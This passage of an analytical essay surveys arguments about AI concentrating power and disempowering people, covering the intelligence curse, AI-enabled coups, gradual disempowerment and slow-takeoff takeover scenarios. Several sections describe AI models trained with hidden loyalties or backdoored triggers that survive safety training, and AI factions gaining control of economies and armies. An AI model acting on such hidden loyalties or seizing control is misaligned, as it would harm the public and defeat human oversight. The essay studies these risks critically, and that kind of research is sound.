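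AI can also shift ownership from workers to companies. Economists have long argued that an asset should belong to the person whose effort and knowledge a contract can't capture, because owning it gives her a reason to use them. If AI can record what she does, that reason for her to own the asset disappears. George Baker and Thomas Hubbard found in 2004 that American truck drivers became less likely to own their trucks once on-board computers could show companies how they drove.

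The best objection is that AI can also give the centre's advantages to people outside it. If agents let independent shopkeepers order together and get three-quarters of the bulk discount, each is £450 a week better off and the chain has no advantage. Local knowledge also keeps changing. When rivals and customers all use AI, their behaviour may change faster than headquarters can learn about it, and employees who know that the company is recording them in order to replace them have good reason to withhold what they know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that a major economic argument for spreading decisions out could weaken, but competition law and the ownership of data will affect the outcome as much as efficiency does.

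### Owners and rulers who no longer need workers

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply what political scientists call the resource curse to AI. A government funded by oil can neglect its people because it doesn't depend on their taxes. A government funded by taxes on wages has a selfish reason to build schools and roads. If spending $10,000 on a child's education raises the tax she will pay by $30,000, even a ruler who doesn't care about her will spend it. Drago and Laine argue that AI able to do all the work would turn every country into something like an oil state. Educating children would no longer bring in any tax, and companies would have no reason to train or pay people.

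Wide access to AI doesn't stop power from concentrating and may even speed it up. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, on Zuckerberg's earlier promise of superintelligence for everyone. Adler points out that "everyone" includes business owners, who will automate other people's work if they can. People also can't live by hiring out their agents, because if everybody has an agent that can keep accounts, nobody needs to pay for accounting. They would need to own something that remains scarce, such as land or data centres.

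Zuckerberg expects employment to grow. His main argument is that computing power will always be limited, so it makes sense to use it for valuable inventions and leave existing jobs to people. If an hour of computing could earn $100 in drug research or save $20 by replacing a clerk, its owner will use it for the research and keep the clerk. The argument is sound, but it doesn't protect the clerk's pay. If new data centres cut the price of that hour to $2, no employer will pay her more than $2 to do the same work.

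Institutions can protect people whose work nobody needs. Pensioners are the strongest counterexample to Drago and Laine. Most of them do no paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have shared in the proceeds. Economists also dispute the resource curse itself. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over more than a century and found in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian.

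But voting helps pensioners only because governments obey election results, and one reason they obey is that soldiers, officials and taxpayers might otherwise refuse to cooperate. Workers also support generous pensions because they expect to grow old. We don't know whether democracy would last if nearly everybody were in the pensioners' position, because no country has yet been in that situation. Drago and Laine don't think the outcome is inevitable, and they recommend stronger democratic institutions and AI that makes people more useful.

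### Seizing a state with obedient AI

People trying to seize power illegally have always needed many others to help them. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament, but its officers refused and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who might refuse.

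They describe three ways a small group could come to control enough AI. A head of state or of a company could openly have AI systems built to obey him personally, then use them in place of officers and civil servants. A few people at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its customers. If an army then used that model in its weapons, the plotters would secretly have power over the army, and the model could pass on its loyalty when it helped build its successors. Or a few people could have sole access to an AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design, which would be like having a huge and perfectly loyal staff.

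Hidden loyalties are technically plausible. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained a model to behave well until it met a particular trigger, and found that standard safety training didn't reliably remove the hidden behaviour. The behaviour was fairly simple, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a much more complicated loyalty could get past an army's own tests.

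The best objection is that a coup of this kind needs several things to go wrong at once. Armed forces adopt new equipment slowly, and they can buy AI from several suppliers, test it and keep people in charge of weapons. If other companies and countries have AI of similar strength, they can help detect and resist the plot. Released models from the leading developers have so far stayed similar in capability, which suggests that no one group will have a great advantage. Davidson and colleagues could answer that a government in an arms race may not take the time to test its weapons, and that an elected leader may not need weapons if he can gradually replace officials who would object to his orders with compliant AI.

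Zuckerberg's case for wide access is strongest here, because exclusive access is one of the conditions that make such a coup possible. Sharing a model does less to counter hidden loyalties, because people are unlikely to discover them through ordinary work. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the most powerful systems.

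### Whether fear of takeover justifies concentration

Some people think fear of an AI takeover itself leads to concentrated power. Zuckerberg calls it "inherently problematic" to claim AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in 2023 that rules keeping powerful models from the public would leave those models with the companies and governments most able to abuse them. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that limiting powerful AI to a few suppliers creates single points of failure, because a fault in one model affects everyone who depends on it.

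The charge is fair against policies that keep AI from the public while its developers go on using it. Bostrom's surveillance system would also give enormous power to whoever ran it. But not everyone who fears a takeover wants such measures. Fortune (2026) reports the reply to Zuckerberg from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Aguirre wants governments to arrange a pause in the development of advanced AI, and people to have controllable AI tools in the meantime. A pause that applied to every developer would give none of them exclusive access to a stronger system. It would still need inspectors with the authority to enter any large data centre, but they would have much less power than if they could use the machines themselves.

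Both sides have commercial interests, so those interests don't settle the matter. Companies with the best closed models could gain from rules that keep smaller rivals out. Newton observes that Zuckerberg's proposals, such as faster approval of data centres and the freedom to train models on the output of other companies' models, fit Meta's business closely. People who argue against their employer's position are more telling. Newton reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to develop a framework for slowing and overseeing AI development. One of them was Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research.

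Zuckerberg and the people he criticises also both fear a powerful model that a company keeps to itself. His concern is what its owners could do with it, while theirs is what the model might do on its own. Outside evaluators with full access to unreleased models could help against both dangers by looking for unintended aims and hidden loyalties.

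## How human-led change could still end in loss of human control

People could lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen as companies, governments and individuals choose to use AI wherever it works better than a person. It would not require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot among AI systems. The process starts as the augmentation picture does, with people using AI for their own purposes, but ends with people unable to direct the result.

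### Why societies serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People keep these systems serving them partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the authors think it matters more that the systems can't run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers' pay has stayed at about 60% of the economy for over a century, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people.

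States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. The authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and two generations of schooling helped turn both countries into democracies. Culture depends on people too, because ideas need someone to believe them and pass them on. Beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it, which limited how harmful a popular idea could become.

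AI could end all of these dependencies. Earlier machines took over single tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work, but AI could compete for that work too. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions that no longer need people to drift away from what people want, even if each AI does what its user asked. In the milder version, people stay rich but direct an ever smaller share of what happens. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little influence over the states they live in, even though their artists now have better tools and larger audiences. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

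The first premise is weaker than it looks. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the argument depends on today's institutions already serving people well enough to correct themselves. Being useful has also often failed to protect people. Plantation owners, for example, depended completely on enslaved workers and gave them no political voice. People gain influence from being useful only if they can refuse to cooperate, so the argument applies best to countries where workers can strike and citizens can protest, which is also where people have the most influence to lose.

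Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread among the economy, the state and culture through the same connections that might let a healthy state correct a bad economy, or a healthy culture correct a bad state. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their profits to influence lawmakers and public attitudes. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers could likewise pay for campaigns against laws that protect jobs, while the workers would have less money to defend those laws.

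*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of human control starts with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern everything else. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. That claim is too confident, because when researchers replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election, they found no measurable change in polarisation. AI companions and AI writers could affect culture more than a feed does, but nobody has shown that they set off a wider loss of control.

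### From wages to taxes to political voice

To illustrate the economic part of the argument, suppose a country has a national income of £100 billion, with £60 billion in wages and £40 billion in income from capital, such as profits and rents. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%, so it collects £18 billion from wages and £8 billion from capital. If half the workers went on strike for a year, the government would lose at least £9 billion, or 35% of its revenue, and probably much more because many machines would stand idle.

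AI then doubles national income to £200 billion but cuts wages to £20 billion. At the same tax rates, the government collects £6 billion from wages and £36 billion from capital. It is richer than before, but a strike by half the workers would now cost it only about 7% of its revenue. It also has less reason to pay for schools, as Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse*.

People who have lost their leverage could then lose their political voice. Elections could continue, but a government that ignored the result would face fewer consequences, especially if AI also did the work of soldiers and police. Politicians might also rely on AI to recommend new laws, write them and explain existing ones. Voters could still replace the politicians, but the new ones would get their advice from the same systems.

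Hammond instead expects tax revenue to fall because income shifts from labour to capital and AI accountants help owners avoid tax. In his scenario, the government becomes too poor to help people, whereas the one that Kulveit and colleagues describe can afford to help but has little reason to. Taxing AI would solve only Hammond's problem. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on tokens (the pieces of text that AI models process), argues that countries should pass such a tax before governments stop needing their citizens' support. But a government that lives on AI taxes no longer needs its citizens' work. If it pays them an income, it gains power over them because it can threaten to stop paying.

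The paper cites oil states as evidence and claims that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong, since both governments spend heavily on their citizens. The two countries are better examples of the milder kind of disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but can't vote their rulers out.

### How each user can gain while people together lose

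A person who hands work to AI gets the benefit, but much of the harm falls on other people. For example, 1,000 translators might each be able to earn £100 more a week by letting AI do most of the work. Each one who does this makes clients slightly less dependent on human translators, which lowers every translator's income by 20p a week. If all 1,000 use AI, each gains £100 and loses £200. Yet a translator who refused would give up £100 to save herself 20p, so they all use AI and end up £100 a week worse off.

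The translators could notice this because it affects their income. A loss of influence is harder to see, partly because using AI feels like gaining power. Someone who types one sentence and receives a finished report has achieved more than she could alone, though she decided very little of its content. If a million people do this, each gets a report she likes, but AI chooses most of the facts and arguments in those reports.

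*Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams do better commercially but their work reflects human values less well, that work will still spread. For example, if an editor lets AI choose headlines, it may pick angry ones because they attract more readers. She can overrule it, but she loses readers if rival papers don't overrule theirs. Every team still includes a person, so this could happen while people and AI have complementary strengths, which is when the augmentation picture seems to fit best.

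### A firm that approves faster and faster

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on careful human oversight to lose to firms that don't. A hypothetical wholesaler shows how strong this pressure could be. Its five managers each spend eight hours a day reviewing deals that an AI proposes. A good deal earns £50. One in 50 deals is bad and loses £1,000 if the managers approve it. They catch 90% of the bad deals if they spend 12 minutes on each proposal, half if they spend three minutes, and 10% if they spend 30 seconds.

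| Time per proposal | Proposals reviewed per day | Bad deals approved per day | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 200 | 0.4 | £9,400 |
| 3 minutes | 800 | 8 | £31,200 |
| 30 seconds | 4,800 | 86 | £148,800 |

The fastest managers approve over 200 times as many bad deals as the slowest but earn almost 16 times as much. A rival that reviews quickly can use the extra profit to cut its prices, and a more careful firm then has to speed up or lose its customers. Expecting competitors to stop reviewing after 30 seconds can be enough to make managers do the same, even if they don't believe 30 seconds is enough time.

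Profit also reveals only some kinds of mistake. The firm would notice a deal that loses £1,000, but not one that harms a supplier's workers or makes the firm unable to operate without the AI. After a few years, the managers may have lost the expertise they need to judge the proposals.

The example assumes that the AI never runs out of good deals, which exaggerates the reward for speed. But real firms do give up oversight to increase output. The software company that He and colleagues studied did so when its developers used more AI.

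The wholesaler could keep more control by letting most deals through automatically and having its managers spend 12 minutes on each of 200 deals chosen at random every day. If 2% of deals had a particular fault and a careful review caught it 90% of the time, the managers would have a 97% chance each day of finding at least one case. They could then correct the AI or stop using it. But if only one deal in 10,000 had the fault, the daily chance would be about 2%, so random checks work poorly against rare disasters.

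### Whether people would keep the money

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages could disappear but denies that people as a whole would become poor, because by default people would own the machines. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to owners of capital. If they do, competition between cheap copies would push their wages down to roughly what it costs to run them, leaving them little to save. Governments could also tax AI systems' earnings at more than 50%. Ordinary savers could have AI invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest other people's money.

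Some of the paper's authors replied in the comments that people who live on investments depend on the state to protect their property and can't recover from a loss by going back to work. Someone with a job who loses her savings won't starve, but a pensioner who loses her pension might. Most people in the United States and Canada also couldn't legally buy shares in the leading private AI companies, where much of the growth might happen. Owning the old sources of wealth may not be enough either. English landowners had most of the land when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to industrialists during it.

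Income can also belong to someone who doesn't control it. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends the money. A reader objected that kings didn't give up this power peacefully. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II lost his throne. If rulers tend to give up real power only under threat of force, the history of monarchy resembles a takeover more than a gradual loss of control.

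AI systems could still come to own things if people chose to let them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes holding AI agents accountable through special companies with human owners. It notes that an owner might find it profitable to pay her AIs a salary to spend on their own goals. One such salary would have little effect, but if many owners paid them, AI systems would control a growing share of spending.

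*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests using taxes on AI to give everyone capital and letting them spend only the returns. A grant of £500,000 that earned 4% would pay £20,000 a year without further government help. This would spread wealth much more widely, but a later government could repeal the scheme, and people could no longer resist by going on strike.

The objection gives good reason to doubt that AI would leave all humans poor, but it is less reassuring for people who own nothing. The essay's author expects the process to concentrate wealth and power among a few humans, and guesses that all humans losing power despite AI being aligned with their interests is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

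### Whether honest AI advisers would prevent it

The same essay asks why presidents and heads of AI companies would let themselves lose power if they had honest superintelligent advisers. The advisers would warn them, and only a few dozen people would have to agree on a solution. Kulveit and colleagues reply that leaders already appoint bad advisers when they could have good ones. Companies might also sell AI that flatters its users if users prefer it.

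A warning also isn't enough to solve the problem. An honest adviser could tell the wholesaler's managers that fast approval will eventually make the whole industry lose its independence, but also that slowing down would ruin the firm if its rivals didn't do the same. The managers would need an agreement with their rivals and a way to check that the rivals were keeping it. States would find this even harder. One country's AI could check another's only by inspecting its code and training data, and the second country might refuse for fear that the inspecting AI would spy.

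The effect of AI advisers also depends on whom they serve. Kulveit argues that if a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship. A third option is to give parliament, the courts and the opposition each their own adviser. This would preserve disagreement within the state, but the advisers would be less independent if they all ran on the same model.

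People can let AI make decisions without losing control, just as a passenger chooses where to go without flying the plane. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily disempower people. It defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and having no realistic way to get it back. By that definition, a country that lets AI run its tax system but could return to human officials within a year has not permanently lost control.

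*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also expects a slow process to give people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with the help of better AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) explains why people might still fail to do so. In its scenario, governments keep focusing on visible emergencies, such as a collapsing industry, while nobody deals with people's slow loss of their role in the economy. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but governments have often delayed action on slow problems such as climate change.

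### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, questions whether the process would run so smoothly. He argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and provoke opposing movements. Someone who feels that AI is restricting her freedom may resist it for that reason alone. The European Union, China and the United States also have different laws and histories, so they are unlikely to lose control in the same way at the same time.

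Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the moment when people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to change how it develops. This could happen before the technology arrives. For example, people who believe a prediction that AI will replace everyone could stop AI development, which would make the prediction false. The calls for a slowdown in 2026 are an early example of people acting on such expectations, though they haven't yet redirected the industry.

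Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say too little about conflict. They suggest that AI surveillance and automated forces could suppress a revolt, but a government would have to build these first, and people might revolt before it finished. The two sides partly agree, since Jedlička concedes that some paths could end in the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe, and they think people can still prevent it.

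His historical examples show that timing is crucial. English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. The strike hurt the studios because they couldn't yet make films without writers. It would achieve little against a studio that no longer needed them. Resistance seems most likely to work while AI still depends on people, and a movement that waits until most jobs have gone will have less power to stop the process.

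### Weak institutions facing superintelligence

The change could also begin with people gaining power from AI and end with an AI takeover. Hammond's forecast for the Foundation for American Innovation describes such a path. In it, the strongest models of about 2030 turn out to be easy to control, and the US government requires safety tests for them. Over the following decade, people leave public services for private ones, as the mechanisms described earlier would suggest. In the 2040s, powerful computers become so common that the safety rules break down, and private companies decide who may run new AI systems.

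In Hammond's story, the United States has broken up into small jurisdictions by 2045, and its army is busy with threats inside the country. The story ends as engineers in a rich, self-governing city in California finish training a superintelligence. They know it could be dangerous but want to turn it on, and nobody still has the power to stop them. Hammond argues that the order of risks matters because earlier AI may destroy the institutions that people will need when more dangerous AI arrives.

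If there is a 10% chance that a developer builds an AI that would try to take over, and institutions would stop it 80% of the time, the chance of a takeover is 2%. If weaker institutions would stop it only 20% of the time, the chance rises to 8%, although the AI itself is no more dangerous.

Hammond expects American institutions to start breaking down in the early 2030s, before superintelligence arrives. But AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic in 2026, while courts were still deciding cases about as quickly as before the pandemic. If this continues, superintelligence could arrive while today's governments are still mostly intact. Those governments would be stronger than the ones Hammond expects, but they would have had less time to learn how to regulate AI.

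### From AI assistants to AI factions

Scott Alexander's 2023 takeover stories describe a faster path. AI improves quickly but without a sudden jump, until millions of AI assistants do most intellectual work. People hand over the economy to these assistants because they are useful. In the best version, people ask their AIs to prevent the worst dangers before those dangers grow too complicated for people to understand, and the AIs do it.

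In other versions, AIs acquire aims that differ from people's and form factions, perhaps one for each company's model. Humans become one more faction, and a weak one. Alexander compares this with the European conquest of North America. Native leaders often knew that Europeans threatened them, but a leader losing a war could get help from the British, and his enemy then needed help from the French. Similarly, the United States might give AI more control over its army to keep up with China, and China might do the same, even if both governments distrusted their AI.

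Humans could lose control without the AIs ever rebelling. By the time the AIs' aims conflict openly with people's, they might already run the factories and the armies. Several AI factions might still prefer to keep a common system of law, which could also protect people, but that protection would depend on the factions continuing to benefit from including humans.

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that even a gentler transition would probably end badly. It grants that early superintelligence is fairly kind, that defences stop sudden takeovers, and that AI systems agree to leave Earth alone. But it assumes that nobody fully solves the problem of giving AI the right aims and that no single authority governs all AI systems. Digital minds can copy and change themselves, and those that care more about acquiring resources will end up with more resources and more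 copies.

If such AI systems started with 1% of all resources and increased their holdings by 30% a year, while everyone else's grew by 10%, they would own more than half after about 28 years. They could do this without hating people or breaking any law at the start. Once they had most of the resources, though, an agreement to protect Earth would last only as long as they chose to keep it.

The essay offers a very uncertain guess that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years, and it describes the optimistic assumptions as unrealistic. The argument also depends on resource-hungry systems staying ahead for decades. Groups with unusually high birth rates haven't taken over modern societies, partly because many of their children leave and live like everyone else. This is only weak reassurance, because AI systems could copy their aims more faithfully than parents can pass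 on theirs. Laws could also limit how much any AI system may own, if someone had the power to enforce them.

The author accepts that AI systems that care about people could prevent this outcome by agreeing on permanent safeguards, but only if they did so early, while they were still strong enough to enforce them. An authority strong enough to restrain every other AI system could itself abuse that strength, which brings back the danger of a single power. A reader of the essay replied that nobody could plan so far ahead, just as nobody who saw an early steam engine in 1712 could have foreseen all its consequences. This objection is a good reason to distrust detailed plans, but it doesn't show that waiting is safer.

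### How better institutions could lower the risk

Hammond's argument also implies that better institutions would reduce the risk. If they raised the chance of stopping a dangerous AI from 80% to 95%, the risk in the earlier example would fall from 2% to 0.5%. His forecast allows for this, since he expects some open societies to survive with strong digital governments modelled on Estonia's. Augmentation can therefore make a takeover less likely if AI helps officials, judges and inspectors as well as companies.

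Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how hard new laws are for people to understand. They also want AI delegates that represent people faithfully, faster democratic procedures and better forecasting. One method would let people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy, so voters could compare the forecasts before choosing. At the wholesaler, similar tools could show managers which kinds of deals make the firm harder to run without AI.

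*Gradual Disempowerment* treats legal limits on AI as a temporary measure. The more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and a country that adopts strict limits alone may fall behind the others. More democracy isn't a complete answer either, because AI could persuade voters to give up their own power. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, takes the argument seriously but finds all the known solutions horrible.

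Tools for reasoning can also help people who would misuse them. A forecast that citizens use to spot a bad law could help a government predict and prevent their protest. Tools that let people check those in power, such as an AI that explains a budget to voters, seem more useful against this risk than tools that only make governments more efficient.

As Kulveit and Hadshar argue in *Cyborg periods*, people would be better prepared if AI improved negotiation and government before it automated AI research. Companies currently have more reason to automate their own research, because doing so gives them better products. Governments could change this by paying for public tools and requiring developers to give outside inspectors AI as capable as the systems they inspect. Inspectors could then check far more of a developer's work than they could read themselves, though they would still need to test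 their own AI on cases where they already knew the answer.
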